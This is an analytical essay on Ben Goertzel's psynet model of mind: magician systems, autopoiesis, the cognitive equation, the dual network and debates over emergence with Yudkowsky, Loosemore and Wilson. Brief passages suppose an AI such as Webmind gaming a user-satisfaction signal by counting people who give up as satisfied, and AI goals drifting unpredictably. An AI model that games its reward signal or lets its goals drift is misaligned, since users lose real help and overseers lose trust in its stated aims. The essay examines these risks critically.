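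Webmind may also have drawn on Peirce's logic. His essay connects the law of mind with three kinds of inference: deduction, induction and hypothesis, later usually called abduction. In his example of hypothesis, he meets a man on a train who holds several opinions typical of a "mugwump", a high-minded political reformer, and infers that the man has the other traits of the type. Webmind's reasoning component was meant to perform all three kinds of inference, but the company took part of the component's design from NARS, an earlier system by its research director, Pei Wang. Peirce himself might have doubted that a computer could perform all three, since, according to *Peirce and Formalization of Thought*, he distinguished three types of thought, only one of which was simple enough for a computer.

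Goertzel's formula leaves out much of Peirce's theory of signs. For Peirce, a sign produces an interpretant, which is itself a sign open to further interpretation. Goertzel's C is more like a decoder that turns B back into A. This works for a compressed file but not for smoke as a sign of fire, because nobody can reconstruct a fire from its smoke. Peirce distinguished icons, which resemble their objects, from indices such as smoke, which have a real connection with their objects, and from symbols such as words, which depend on convention. Goertzel's definition of a pattern covers icons best.

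The broader definition of meaning recovers some of what is missing, because it also counts patterns that occur near an entity and can therefore associate smoke with fire. But this association works equally well in both directions, so it doesn't explain why people take smoke as a sign of fire rather than the reverse.

### Patterns and the observer

Goertzel states that pattern and meaning are subjective, because they depend on who measures simplicity and which transformations that observer permits. Peirce held nearly the opposite view. He lists "a logical realism of the most pronounced type" among the doctrines his essay is meant to support, and he regards general ideas as at least as real as the feelings that make them up.

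Algorithmic information theory puts some limit on this subjectivity. If two observers measure simplicity by the shortest program on two different general-purpose computers, their results can differ by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of the program that makes one computer imitate the other. This difference hardly matters for a huge body of data, but for a single concept it could be larger than the quantity being measured, so two minds might reasonably disagree about whether a pattern is there.

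Intelligence becomes subjective too, because its definition depends on complexity and therefore on pattern. He suggests that dolphins might seem unintelligent by human measures of simplicity but highly intelligent by their own. He concludes that the definition is useful in practice only for comparing entities with largely the same goals and environments. This fits badly with his 2001 forecast that a later version of Webmind would probably be dramatically smarter than humans overall, since Webmind's environment of text and numerical data is very different from a person's.

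This definition of meaning also makes a goal harder to specify. Webmind's designers could give it the goal of making users happy, but the program would act on whatever patterns it associated with happy users. The 1999 design called for judging an answer partly by how often the user had to rephrase the question. A program that learned from this signal might count people who gave up after one try as satisfied. A programmer who inspected the goal would still see it labeled as making users happy.

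An entity's meaning includes the patterns that emerge between it and other entities, so even a goal that the program had understood correctly might change in meaning when other entities changed, without anyone editing the goal. Peirce considered some development of purposes essential to being a person. He argued that if a person's ends were already explicit, there would be no room for growth, and that "the mere carrying out of predetermined purposes is mechanical".

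## Autopoiesis and how groups of agents keep themselves in being

Peirce's law describes how ideas spread and fade, but a mind also needs some of its ideas to last. In the psynet model, single magicians soon perish, so lasting ideas depend on groups of magicians that keep re-creating their own members. Goertzel took the term for this, autopoiesis, from biology and changed its meaning more than he acknowledged.

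### The living cell

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis" (roughly, "self-making") in the early 1970s, while trying to say what distinguishes living things from everything else. Their standard example was a single cell. Enzymes and other molecules in the cell take part in reactions that build more of the cell's molecules, including the enzymes themselves. Some of the products form the membrane, which holds the rest close enough together for the reactions to continue.

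Under Maturana and Varela's definition, the components of an autopoietic system must keep regenerating the network of processes that produced them, and must mark the system off as a distinct unit in the space where they exist. A car factory doesn't qualify, because it makes cars, not factories. Neither does a crystal, Goertzel's early model for a growing mind, because it only arranges molecules it didn't produce. Paraphrasing the definition in *From Complexity to Creativity*, Goertzel stresses that such systems conserve structure rather than energy, as a body does when it uses up energy to stay organized.

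People who applied autopoiesis outside biology have not always required a boundary. Iba (2010), in *An Autopoietic Systems Theory for Creativity*, defines an autopoietic system as a unity organized by a particular network of processes that produce its elements. *Autopoiesis in Creativity and Art* (2016) also applies the theory to creative work, but describes a creative system as a clearly delineated and bounded network.

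### Magicians without a membrane

Goertzel's version of autopoiesis keeps the idea that a system produces itself but doesn't require a boundary. In a magician system, agents called magicians act on one another. Magician A may turn B into C, or two magicians may jointly create another. An antimagician is the opposite of a particular magician, and both vanish when they meet. At each time step, the magicians' actions produce a provisional population, all magician-antimagician pairs are removed, and whatever remains is the new population. A magician carries over to the next step only if something re-creates it. Goertzel calls a magician system autopoietic if it is an attractor of this process. In the simplest case, the population reproduces itself exactly at every step.

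A later chapter of *From Complexity to Creativity* turns this into algebra. A plus sign pools magicians, an asterisk means that one acts on another, and −B is the antimagician of B. Suppose that A acting on A produces −B, while every other pairing of A and B produces B. A population with one of each then becomes

(A + B) * (A + B) = −B + B + B + B = 2B.

The antimagician cancels one B and leaves two. Under the rule in *Chaotic Logic*, creating a single anti-B eliminates B altogether, so the same population would die out.

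Antimagicians allow the system to compute. In a section written with Harold Bowman, a friend who helped him work out the model, Goertzel uses magicians called Fanny, Geronimo and Hattie. If Fanny turns herself into Hattie but turns Geronimo into anti-Hattie, then Hattie appears only when Geronimo is absent, which is the logical operation NOT. A magician that creates something only from a pair performs AND. Since these two operations are enough to build any computer, a magician system can imitate any program. Calling the mind a magician system therefore rules out very little unless the model also specifies what kinds of magicians there are and which can act on which.

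Without a membrane, it can be unclear what belongs to a group. In one of the book's examples, the magicians follow these rules:

- Fanny turns herself into Geronimo, and Geronimo into Fanny.
- Geronimo turns himself into himself, and Fanny into Hattie.
- Hattie turns Fanny into Geronimo.

Both the trio and Geronimo alone reproduce themselves at every step, so production by itself doesn't settle whether the unit is the trio or the single magician inside it. In a cell, the membrane would settle what counts as the unit.

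In *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel wrote that the only substantive difference between his idea and Varela's was that Varela thought autopoietic systems could not be computed. By 1997 he acknowledged that his usage "may not accord precisely" with what Maturana and Varela intended, but he still considered the meaning very close. Neither passage mentions the boundary. He came nearer to it in the algebra chapter of *From Complexity to Creativity*, where he reserved "true autopoiesis" for spatial structure that maintains itself. The psynet model has a kind of space, since its magicians sit on a graph and have neighbors, but it doesn't require a group to build its own boundary.

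Varela himself argued in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* that calling human institutions autopoietic was a category mistake. He preferred the broader word "autonomy" for systems whose processes depend on one another in a closed network but don't produce a bounded body, and he counted the nervous system among them. By that standard, a self-sustaining belief is autonomous rather than autopoietic. Goertzel could have replied that his magicians do produce one another, at least in software, but he still couldn't have identified a boundary. He had good reason to know the objection, since Varela's book is the only work by either biologist in the reference list of *Chaotic Logic*.

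### The cognitive equation

Many things that reproduce themselves don't think, so Goertzel added a requirement about patterns. In *Chaotic Logic* he imagines mental processes that recognize lines and others that recognize shapes made of lines. A shape recognizer that predicts a certain shape reprograms the line recognizers to look for the lines in that shape. If the line recognizers repeatedly fail to find those lines, they send signals that lead to the creation of new shape recognizers. The processes therefore continually rewrite one another based on the patterns they find.

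The "cognitive equation" is a general rule for systems of this kind. It takes the collection of processes that makes up a mind at one moment and gives the collection at the next:

1. All connected processes act on one another. Goertzel calls the set of everything they produce the Raw Potentiality, R.
2. An operation G alters or thins out this set, for example by keeping each product with only a certain probability.
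3. An operation St finds all the patterns in what is left.
4. A filter discards every pattern that is not also in R, so that only patterns the system itself has produced remain.
5. An operation F makes any final changes, and the result is the new system.

In symbols, the next system is F[R ∩ St(G[R])]. A collection of processes contains many patterns that none of its members has recognized, so without the filter the equation would describe a mind with unlimited skill at recognizing patterns. The filter makes a mind at each moment consist of the patterns it has just recognized in itself.

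A structural conspiracy is a group that stays intact through all these steps. The group produces each of its members, and each member is also a pattern in what the group produces. Goertzel thought the immune system only partly qualified, because antibody types stimulate one another's production but are not usually patterns in one another. He thought language was a better example, because a child can identify nouns and verbs by their position in a sentence but needs some idea of nouns and verbs to learn the rules of position. Once most of such a system is in place, it can generate the rest.

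His smallest example is less convincing. Process f is the command "Repeat x two times", and g is "Repeat x three times". When f acts on g, it produces two copies of g, and when g acts on f, it produces three copies of f. Goertzel argues that f and g are simpler to store than these products and are therefore patterns in them, so both survive. But f has 18 characters and g has 20, so the pair takes 38 characters, only two fewer than two copies of g. If the commands used the numerals 2 and 3, they would be equally long and this saving would disappear.

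The example also depends on a simplified version of the equation that leaves out the filter. Two copies of g are not the same as g, so neither f nor g is among the products, and the filter would remove both.

Isolated facts and raw sense data needn't be patterns in anything else, so a whole mind can be a structural conspiracy only if it can reproduce even these from within. Goertzel accepted this consequence and put it as "we can only see what we can make". His "producibility hypothesis" holds that, to a close approximation, any mental process that isn't a pattern in another can be produced by one process acting on another, where both of those are patterns in other processes. He considered this a testable prediction. In an appendix to *From Complexity to Creativity* he restated it for the dual network, the largest self-producing system in the model, and wrote that if it were disproved he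 would have to abandon the model as unsound.

### Kampis and Fontana

The systems theorist George Kampis had published a similar theory in 1991. He defined a component-system as a system whose own processes assemble and take apart an open-ended variety of components, all made from a fixed pool of building blocks. Kampis suggested picturing LEGO structures that could act on one another to build new structures. His main biological example was a soup of organic molecules. He argued that no computer program could fully describe such a system, because the system produces things that nobody could have specified beforehand.

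Goertzel accepted Kampis's picture but rejected his conclusion. In *Chaotic Logic* he imagines a robot that rebuilds itself and occasionally makes random errors. Nobody could predict what it would become after fifty years, but a computer with a source of random numbers could simulate such robots. He thought Kampis's argument applied only to computers without such a source.

How much Goertzel owed to Kampis is harder to judge. In the same chapter, Goertzel says he devised his "self-generating systems", the general class to which magician systems belong, independently. However, in the next chapter of *Chaotic Logic* he lists component-systems first among the four most important tools for building the cognitive equation. In *From Complexity to Creativity*, he says he introduced the magician model because Kampis, in private communication, didn't fully accept his attempt to reduce component-systems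 to computation. These statements are compatible if Goertzel had the basic idea himself and then worked it out in argument with Kampis. In that case, Kampis strongly influenced the published theory but did not originate it.

Goertzel is more definite about his debt to the logician Peter Aczel. Kampis had complained that ordinary mathematics does not allow a function to act on itself, as the components of these systems seem to do. Goertzel had run into the same problem in his own work and found the solution in Aczel's book on sets that can contain themselves, which he came across in the MIT bookstore.

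There is little evidence that Goertzel drew on Walter Fontana's work. In Fontana's artificial chemistry, small programs collide at random and one acts on the other to produce a third, and groups of programs that maintain one another can emerge. This is very close to a magician system. But the chapter that introduces magicians doesn't mention Fontana, and he appears in the reference list of *Chaotic Logic* only as a co-author, with Bagley and Farmer, of a paper on how a metabolism could emerge. That paper comes from a collection on artificial life that also contained Fontana's account of his chemistry, and Goertzel cites three other papers from the collection. He could easily have read Fontana's account, but that and the resemblance don't establish that he used it.

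### Three magicians and a missing one

Chapter 2 of *From Complexity to Creativity* describes a group of magicians in which a and b combine to make c, b and c make a, and a and c make b. Goertzel writes that such a group is likely to survive, because its members re-create each magician as quickly as it perishes. This is true as long as all three are present.

| | Each magician lasts one step | Each magician lasts two steps |
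|---|---|---|
| Just after the loss | a, b | a, b |
| One step later | c | a, b, c |
| Two steps later | nothing | a, b, c |

The left-hand column follows Goertzel's basic rule, which replaces the whole population at every step. Creating a magician takes two different magicians. Three magicians form three pairs, but two form only one. If one of the three is lost, the remaining two create only one magician, which cannot form a pair, so the next step leaves none.

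So the trio reproduces itself perfectly but can't recover from any loss. It is like a marble balanced on the ridge between the bowl's two hollows, which stays there if nothing touches it but rolls away for good at the slightest push. Such a state isn't normally called an attractor, because nearby states don't move towards it.

The trio can recover from losing c if its members live longer. An undisturbed trio makes new copies of all its members at every step, so fresh copies of a and b remain when c disappears. These make a new c and survive long enough to combine with it at the next step. The trio can't recover if only one magician survives, because it would have nothing to combine with.

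Which agents produce which matters as much as how long each one lasts. If A alone makes B and B alone makes A, and each lasts one step, losing A leaves B, which makes A, which makes B, and so on forever. A and B never exist at the same time again, but the pair doesn't die out. In the trio of Fanny, Geronimo and Hattie, the others replace Hattie within one step if she disappears, but if Fanny disappears, only Geronimo is left from then on.

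A fragile group becomes more fragile when its members' acts of creation can fail at random. Goertzel calls the probability that a structural conspiracy survives a step its "solidity". If there is one copy each of a, b and c, each lasts one step, and each act of creation succeeds 90% of the time, the solidity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The chance of lasting ten steps is about 4%. Having many copies would help. Goertzel and Bowman argued that, with enough duplication, a magician system can compute to any desired accuracy even when its spells often fail.

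Goertzel knew that some self-producing groups would fall apart as soon as outside magicians interfered with them. In chapter 2 he reserves the word "autopoietic" for the robust ones and refers the reader to an appendix for the formal definition, but the appendices define the dual network instead and contain no measure of robustness. Elsewhere he applies the word to any group that reproduces itself. His claim that thoughts are autopoietic explains their persistence only if he means robust groups, because a thought has to survive interruptions.

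He did offer a rough argument, in *From Complexity to Creativity*, about when self-producing groups should arise. He supposes that each possible act of creation has some small probability of existing. With 100 magicians, and acts that each involve two creators and one product, about a million acts are possible. The critical probability is around one in 10,000, which gives about 100 working acts, or one per magician. Far below this level, he argues, large self-producing groups are very unlikely. Above it they soon become almost inevitable, although too many connections would let every disturbance spread through the whole system. He called the idea speculative. It also covers only whether magicians are connected, and a connected group can still be fragile, as in the trio where every member helps to make both of the others.

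### Beliefs that keep themselves going

In *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel treats a belief as a process that files an item in memory as if it had a certain pattern, without checking that it does. A belief system is a set of beliefs that on balance support one another, so that greater confidence in one usually increases confidence in the others. The set can contain contradictions as long as the support outweighs them.

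A thought can then persist because it is useful for the mind's current goals, or because it belongs to a group that keeps reproducing itself after the original stimulus has gone. An AI's values could presumably persist for either reason too. Goertzel saw benefits in self-reproduction as well as drawbacks. He compared belief systems to an immune system, because a stable set of beliefs can handle the many queries that come up from lower levels of the mind so that the higher levels don't have to.

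At first he hoped to use this distinction to define rationality. His father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel, was writing a book about political ideologues and had been unable to find a test to separate ideological from rational thinking. In *Chaotic Logic*, Ben Goertzel proposed that every successful belief system is both an attractor of the cognitive equation and productive, meaning that it creates new patterns in response to its surroundings. Systems that survive mainly by being attractors tend to be "monological" and irrational, while those that survive mainly by being productive are "dialogical", meaning that their explanations are relevant to what they explain and vary with it.

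Psychologists later used the word "monological" for the finding that belief in one conspiracy theory reinforces belief in others. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, criticizes this use of the idea, which goes back to a 1994 paper by Ted Goertzel. He notes that the psychologists Sutton and Douglas had also come to see problems with attributing such belief systems to conspiracy theorists. The criticism is about whether the label fits conspiracy theorists, not whether beliefs can sustain themselves in the way Ben Goertzel described.

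A more basic problem with his test is that a false theory could pass it. By his own account, it measures only how beliefs relate to the rest of the mind, not their content or their connection with the outside world. He admitted that a paranoid person's conspiracy theory could be impressively inventive. If its explanations also varied with events and fitted their details, it could pass the test.

Three years later, in *From Complexity to Creativity*, he was more cautious. He still held that many "poor" belief systems survive mainly by reproducing themselves, but he added that many sensible ones also have to do so for a time. He concluded that systems theory "clarifies but does not solve" the problem of telling them apart. Copernican astronomy may have been one of these sensible systems. *Chaotic Logic* recounts that early Copernicans could explain only vaguely why objects don't fly off a moving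 Earth, and that there was no convincing explanation until around the time of Newton.

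## Chaos theory, attractors and the dual network

A mind could be full of self-sustaining beliefs and still have no overall order. Goertzel proposed that order arises because these groups of magicians settle together into one very large attractor, the dual network. He took the vocabulary from chaos theory and much of the mechanism from theories of how brains, ideas and computer programs evolve.

### The borrowings

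A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but small differences in its starting state grow so quickly that nobody can predict its details for long. If an error doubles at every step, an error of one part in a thousand is as large as the quantity itself after ten steps. The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast errors grow. A chaotic system can still have a strange attractor, in which it never repeats itself exactly but stays within a recognizable range of behavior. Similarly, nobody can forecast the temperature on a particular day next year, but January in New York will almost certainly be colder than July.

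Goertzel included this mixture of disorder and order in his 1997 definition of intelligence. He calls an environment hard to predict if its exact details are unpredictable (it might have a high Lyapunov exponent) but its broader patterns carry over moderately well from past to future. Exact prediction is useless in such an environment. In *Chaotic Logic* he concludes that an intelligent system must instead recognize patterns in the past, store them and assume that some of them will continue.

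Researchers on neural networks had already made precise the idea that a memory is an attractor. Goertzel describes the Hopfield network, whose designer chooses the connections so that the network has certain resting states. The network eventually settles into one of these states, whatever pattern of active and inactive neurons it starts from. If the resting states are stored memories, the network can recover a complete memory from a damaged version, provided the damaged version lies in that memory's basin of attraction.

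For the biological version, Goertzel credits the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that thoughts are groups of neurons that keep stimulating one another. In *A Theory of Cortical Dynamics* (1997), the chapter that applies the model to the brain, he calls Hebb's framework still the best guide to how mind emerges from brain. He also cites Walter Freeman's work on the olfactory cortex as the best evidence that the brain has complex periodic and chaotic attractors. However, the mathematics of Hopfield networks doesn't carry over to magicians. A Hopfield network has a fixed set of neurons and is guaranteed to settle down, whereas magicians keep replacing one another and Goertzel offers no comparable guarantee for them.

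Gerald Edelman's theory of the brain, neural Darwinism, is closer to the psynet model. Its basic units are groups of perhaps 10,000 to 50,000 neurons. Connected groups that tend to be active together form a "map". Maps grow stronger if they are active when things go well and weaker if they are active when things go badly, and the natural chaos of neural activity keeps supplying variations. In 1999 Goertzel called the magician system "merely one small step beyond" this theory. The step is to treat the groups' passing states, rather than the groups themselves, as the things that transform one another.

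This makes Edelman a better-documented source than Minsky for the idea of a mind as a competing population. But Goertzel also says he introduced magicians because of his argument with Kampis, so the "small step" may describe how the two theories are related rather than how he got from one to the other.

In *The Evolving Mind* (1993), Goertzel writes that his theory has much in common with the ideas of Edelman, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms. He credits Bateson with perhaps the most eloquent account of ideas evolving by natural selection. But Goertzel later recalled that he hadn't read Bateson when he first developed his theory of pattern, so Bateson is more likely to have influenced the evolutionary part of the model than its starting point.

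Goertzel borrows the genetic algorithm from Holland. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem. In each round it favors the fitter ones, makes small random changes to them (mutation) and swaps parts between them (crossover). Goertzel uses all three operations to explain how a mind creates new ideas.

### A hierarchy and a web in one network

In the dual network's hierarchy, complex structures govern how the simpler ones below them form. Goertzel's favorite engineering example was the work of Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT. Brooks first built modules that could handle simple perception and movement by themselves, then added a higher level that loosely regulated them. Goertzel cites these robots, along with research on vision and movement, as support for the idea of a hierarchy, but doesn't say he got the idea from them.

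Under Goertzel's principle, whenever two items are associated in the web, some other process recognizes a pattern connecting them. Roughly, information passes up the hierarchy in perception, down it in action and sideways along the web in remembering.

As an example of how one network could do all this, suppose a mind has magicians for dog, wolf, cat, lion, trout and shark. The hierarchy groups them by kind, with dog and wolf under a canine process, cat and lion under a feline process, and both processes under a mammal process. Trout and shark come under a fish process. Each animal also has associative links to whatever shares patterns with it. If the strongest links join dog to wolf and cat to lion, weaker ones join these two pairs, and the weakest join the mammals to the fish, the web forms clusters within clusters that match the branches of the hierarchy. The canine process can then bring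 up wolf when the mind thinks of a dog, and can also guide what the visual processes look for when something doglike appears.

Goertzel called this nesting the "fractal structure of mind", because the same arrangement recurs at every scale. The two structures can only match approximately. Thinking of a dog also brings a cat to mind, since both are pets, and a pet owner may link dogs more strongly with cats than with wolves. The mind could then sort animals into pets and wild animals instead, and it would still be a dual network. The model requires the two structures to fit each other, but doesn't specify which categories they should contain.

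In an appendix, Goertzel tries to measure how far a system is a dual network. One score, for association, is the average amount of pattern that emerges between each node and its neighbors, as recognized by the neighbors. Another, for hierarchy, multiplies two quantities:

- how much the magicians on one level act on those a level below to produce magicians two levels below
- how much emergent pattern the higher magicians recognize among those two levels below

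The overall degree is the product of the scores for association and hierarchy, so a system with no association scores zero, however hierarchical it is. Goertzel called the definition "exceedingly unsightly". A more serious problem is that it has no term for clusters within clusters, which were supposed to connect the two structures. It also sets no threshold above which a system counts as a dual network.

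He also looked for the structure in the brain. In *A Theory of Cortical Dynamics* he matches the hierarchy to the layers of the cortex, and the web to groups of pyramidal cells, a type of large neuron, within each layer. He concedes that nobody had conclusively shown that the layers work as a hierarchy, and that with some imagination almost any process can be described as recognizing patterns. The best-known hierarchy in vision also runs between areas of the cortex rather than between layers. Signals pass from the primary visual cortex to a series of further areas, each with its own layers.

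### Making new forms and keeping old ones

Goertzel describes the dual network's dynamics as a balance between evolution, which creates new forms and moves things to new places, and self-production, which keeps things as they are. A mind with too much evolution becomes unstable, and one with too much self-production stops responding to the world.

Suppose the mind in the example learns about whales. At first it knows four patterns that whales share with fish: fins, a tail, a streamlined body and life in the sea. So it places the whale near the shark. Later it learns that whales breathe air, have warm blood, bear live young, produce milk and have a little hair. The whale now shares five patterns with the mammals and only four with the fish, so the mind moves it near the mammals. The mammal process can no longer predict four legs for every member, and the fish process loses a member that has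 no gills.

This one move in memory changes two of the mind's control programs. In genetic-algorithm terms, a part crosses over from one program to another and the programs mutate. For Goertzel, reorganizing memory and creating new mental programs are therefore the same process. During the move, self-production keeps dog, wolf and the rest of the mammal group in place. If every new fact moved everything, the higher processes would have nothing stable to learn from.

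To call this evolution, Goertzel needed a definition of fitness that didn't reduce natural selection to "survival of the survivors". He had already measured an organism's fitness by the pattern that emerges between it and its environment. A camouflaged insect on bark is fit in this sense because its markings repeat those of the bark. He adapted the measure to magicians, using the pattern that emerges between each one and its neighbors. Goertzel argues that the mind evolves by natural selection because processes that fit their neighbors well are less likely to move.

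Goertzel says that a system evolves by natural selection if its fitter members reproduce more successfully, but he shows only that fitter processes stay where they are. Yudkowsky raised a similar point in May 2002 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, after Goertzel had appealed to Edelman's authority. Yudkowsky, who hadn't read Edelman, asked how a neural map could copy itself. The nearest thing he knew of was the loss of most connections during the brain's early development, which he called "survival of the stable" and distinguished from differential replication. Goertzel could perhaps repair the argument, since magicians re-create one another, but he would have to show that the fitter ones leave more copies.

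The two forces can also work against each other. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a person who both loves and hates their mother could validly conclude that cats can fly. Goertzel replies that a dual network would hardly ever combine ideas as unrelated as mothers and flying cats. If some process did reason this way, it would accept every statement and be useless at recognizing patterns, so natural selection would soon eliminate it. This argument works for an isolated process, but one that belongs to a self-producing group could survive despite being useless, as Goertzel thought many irrational beliefs did.

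### The argument that the dual network is an attractor

Goertzel also tried to show mathematically that a mind could stay in this structure. In 1997 he outlined a proof by induction, which builds a large attractor out of smaller ones:

1. Take a set of processes that are all attractors of the cognitive equation, the rule that turns the mind at one moment into the mind at the next.
2. Arrange them in a flat web of association, M.
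3. Place above M a second flat web, N, whose members recognize the patterns that emerge between members of M and supervise them.
4. The combination of M and N is then also an attractor.

In the animal example, M would contain dog, wolf, cat and lion, while N would contain the canine and feline processes. Repeating the step adds the mammal process and then further levels.

Everything depends on the fourth step, which the chapter states without deriving it. Two attractors don't automatically combine into a third. In Goertzel's algebra of magicians, suppose that A acting on itself produces A, and B acting on itself produces B, so that each survives alone. If A acting on B produces −A, and B acting on A produces −B, then

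(A + B) * (A + B) = A − A − B + B = 0,

and both disappear. This doesn't refute Goertzel's step, because he adds the condition that N recognizes patterns in M. But that condition would have to prevent this kind of interference, and he doesn't show that it does.

The first step is uncertain too. The induction needs items at the bottom that already reproduce themselves, and raw sense data may not. This could explain why Goertzel calls the result a theorem in the main text but, in an appendix to the same chapter, still lists the self-production of the dual network as an unproved hypothesis. It is the weakest of four:

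| Hypothesis | Claim |
|---|---|
| Producibility | A large dual network reproduces itself. |
| Probable producibility | It also has a wide basin, so a magician system is reasonably likely to reach it from an arbitrary start. |
| Exclusivity | No other abstract structure has such a basin. |
| Psynet | A system is generally intelligent if and only if the dual network is a prominent pattern in it. |

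Even if the induction is sound, it supports only the first hypothesis, that a dual network would persist once formed. It doesn't show how large the basin is, and Goertzel himself writes that nobody had ruled out other attractors, which he calls "an important open question".

Yet the same chapter describes the psynet as "necessary and sufficient for mind". The first three hypotheses together wouldn't establish this. They apply only to magician systems, so they don't rule out minds that work in some other way. Even among magician systems, an intelligent structure might have a basin so narrow that a system would rarely enter it by chance, though an engineer could start the system there. The hypotheses wouldn't establish sufficiency either, because a network could keep its memory in perfect order forever without achieving any goals.

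In *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel argued more directly that the dual network is necessary, because only one type of structure can recognize, store and project patterns as an intelligent system must. An intelligent system probably needs memory and some control over perception and action, but it doesn't follow that a single network has to provide both.

The size of the basin matters to anyone building such a mind. Goertzel applied the same idea to children learning to talk. If the attractor for language has a wide basin, children need no inborn knowledge of language, but if the basin is narrow, they may need something inborn to start them in the right place. Nobody had estimated the basin's size, even for formal languages. For AI, he saw a range of options, from building in the dual network at the start to connecting processes arbitrarily and hoping it would appear. In 1997 he could not tell which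 would work best. He and his colleagues later tried to make the structure appear in software.

A wide basin would make the structure more reliable without making the mind's aims more predictable. Two minds with opposite goals could both be dual networks, just as two libraries can use the same catalogue system for different books. This limits what anyone can infer about an AI's values from the dual network, which Goertzel later used to criticize Friendly AI.

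### Emergence as an explanation

The main objection to this way of theorizing came from Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), written for a collection that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. Yudkowsky argued that AI suffered from "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. He thought that intelligence depended on many specialized, interdependent subsystems. He pointed out that knowing a bicycle consists of atoms doesn't tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them. Some useful properties of a higher level may emerge from the level below, but evolution had to shape the others separately.

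Yudkowsky proposed "Necessary but not sufficient" as a motto for AI designers. He applied it to his own theory, which has five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A project wouldn't succeed merely by having five levels, because they had to be the right ones.

Goertzel agreed with part of this. In 1997 he had criticized neural network and genetic algorithm researchers for assuming that methods that worked on toy problems would scale up to a whole mind. He wanted to start from the overall structure and work down. But he thought one overall structure was sufficient, while Yudkowsky thought no such general description could be enough. When the two discussed the paper on SL4, Yudkowsky wrote that Novamente, Goertzel's next system, had "the wrong components and the wrong levels of organization". On this view, a system with the wrong parts won't develop the right emergent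 qualities.

Yudkowsky (2007) later came to object to "emergence" as an explanation in its own right. *The Futility of Emergence* argues that everything larger than a quark is emergent and that the word adds no predictions. He accepts statements of the form "X emerges from Y" when Y is a specific model, as when chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms according to quantum electrodynamics. He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether anything has been lost.

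Parts of the psynet model pass this test. The model describes a belief as an emergent group of magicians that produce one another. Without the word "emergent", the rules for magicians remain, and anyone can use them to work out by hand whether a given group survives. The claim that such groups self-organize into a dual network does much worse. Goertzel describes the parts and the finished structure in some detail, but he does not explain how long the change would take or what would prevent it, so "self-organize" only names the result that a theory would have to explain.

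Goertzel has answered that emergence has a definite meaning. Notes to an interview with him, in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Emergence, Reduction & Artificial Intelligence*, repeat his definition of it as patterns that appear when things come together and that none of the parts has alone. This definition excludes some cases, which answers the complaint that everything is emergent. For example, two unrelated random strings placed side by side contain no pattern that was missing from both. But identifying an emergent pattern still doesn't explain how it arose.

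The philosopher David Chalmers considered a narrower definition of emergence, in which complex, interesting behavior comes from combining simple mechanisms in simple ways. He wanted to exclude programs written in the old business language COBOL, which are complex because of how a programmer arranged their parts. By this standard Webmind, with its many purpose-built components, would have been less emergent than the theory behind it.

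In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers separates strong emergence, which nobody could deduce from the lower level even in principle, from weak emergence, which is merely unexpected. Goertzel's version is the weak kind. In 2005 he defined an unpredictable emergent phenomenon as behavior of a whole system that one could in principle predict from its parts, but only with an extremely difficult computation. Under this definition, whether a behavior counts as emergent depends partly on the limits of the person predicting it.

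*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives a more useful definition, drawn from complexity science. It calls a property emergent if scientists can describe it by replacing many detailed mechanisms with a few effective variables. Temperature and pressure, for example, summarize the motions of the molecules in a gas. The dual network would be emergent in this sense if a few measurements of it predicted what a mind would do. Goertzel's scores for association and hierarchy are obvious candidates, but he gives no law connecting them to behavior.

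Other critics have accused Yudkowsky of choosing easy targets. *Is Emergence Magic?* says he attacked confused people's versions of emergence and ignored its leading proponents. When a commenter offered superconductivity as a perfect example of emergence, Yudkowsky replied that non-superconductivity was emergent too, and that this was the problem. The accusation is partly fair, because physicists have detailed theories of superconductivity and don't use "emergence" as a substitute for them. It is a weaker defense of Goertzel, who had no comparable theory of how a dual network forms.

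Richard Loosemore offered a more fundamental defense of complexity theory. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, a September 2005 message to Yudkowsky, Loosemore (2005) complained that people had misunderstood what he meant by the theory's relevance to AI. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore (2006) describes the systems he had in mind as made up of many simple, nearly identical elements that exchange messages and adapt, and says that some of them behave chaotically. He argued that nobody can derive the overall behavior of a complex system from its local rules by analysis, and that minds seem to be such systems. If he was right, it would be unreasonable to demand a derivation of the dual network from the rules for magicians, but only experiments could support the claim that the network forms.

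Later that month Michael Wilson, who was working on related problems and broadly supported Yudkowsky's institute, set out his side's position on the same list. He accepted that the brain is a complex system, and that someone might build an AI through emergence with enough computing power, neuroscience or luck, but he thought doing so was a very bad idea. He also complained that complexity theory had produced "a vast amount of hype" and very few useful predictions in other fields, although he admitted he knew it mainly from the science press.

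Wilson was mainly concerned about goals. He didn't mind any amount of emergence in an AI's thinking as long as its goals stayed within fixed bounds, but he expected them to change unpredictably without strong constraints. Goertzel's own definition of emergence supports this worry. If an emergent mind's behavior is too hard to predict from its parts, its future goals may be as well, unless its designers make the goal system an exception.

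## What the experiments and the Webmind software showed about emergence

Goertzel had run some small experiments on self-organization before he founded the company, and Webmind was in effect a much larger one. He or his programmers had built in most of the structure that appeared in the experiments and in Webmind.

### Genetic algorithms

Davis and Principe had shown that a simple genetic algorithm with a finite population is not guaranteed to end up with a population made entirely of the best candidate. In *From Complexity to Creativity*, Goertzel studied an idealized version with an infinitely large population. He proved that, without mutation and with a single best candidate, a population consisting only of that candidate is an attractor. Chance keeps more variety in finite populations, and he thought this variety might be worth having.

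He also gave a formula for how much one round of the algorithm stretches or shrinks the differences between similar populations. If there are K possible types of candidate, and m is the average fitness of the population, the factor is

constant × (product of the K types' fitnesses) / m^K.

The factor falls as the population gets fitter, so the search covers a wide area at first and then narrows. People and animals also learn quickly at first and slowly later. According to Goertzel, mutation only multiplies the factor by a constant, so it can't produce this pattern. He took this as a strong hint that a theory of the mind as an evolving system needs crossover, the swapping of parts between candidates.

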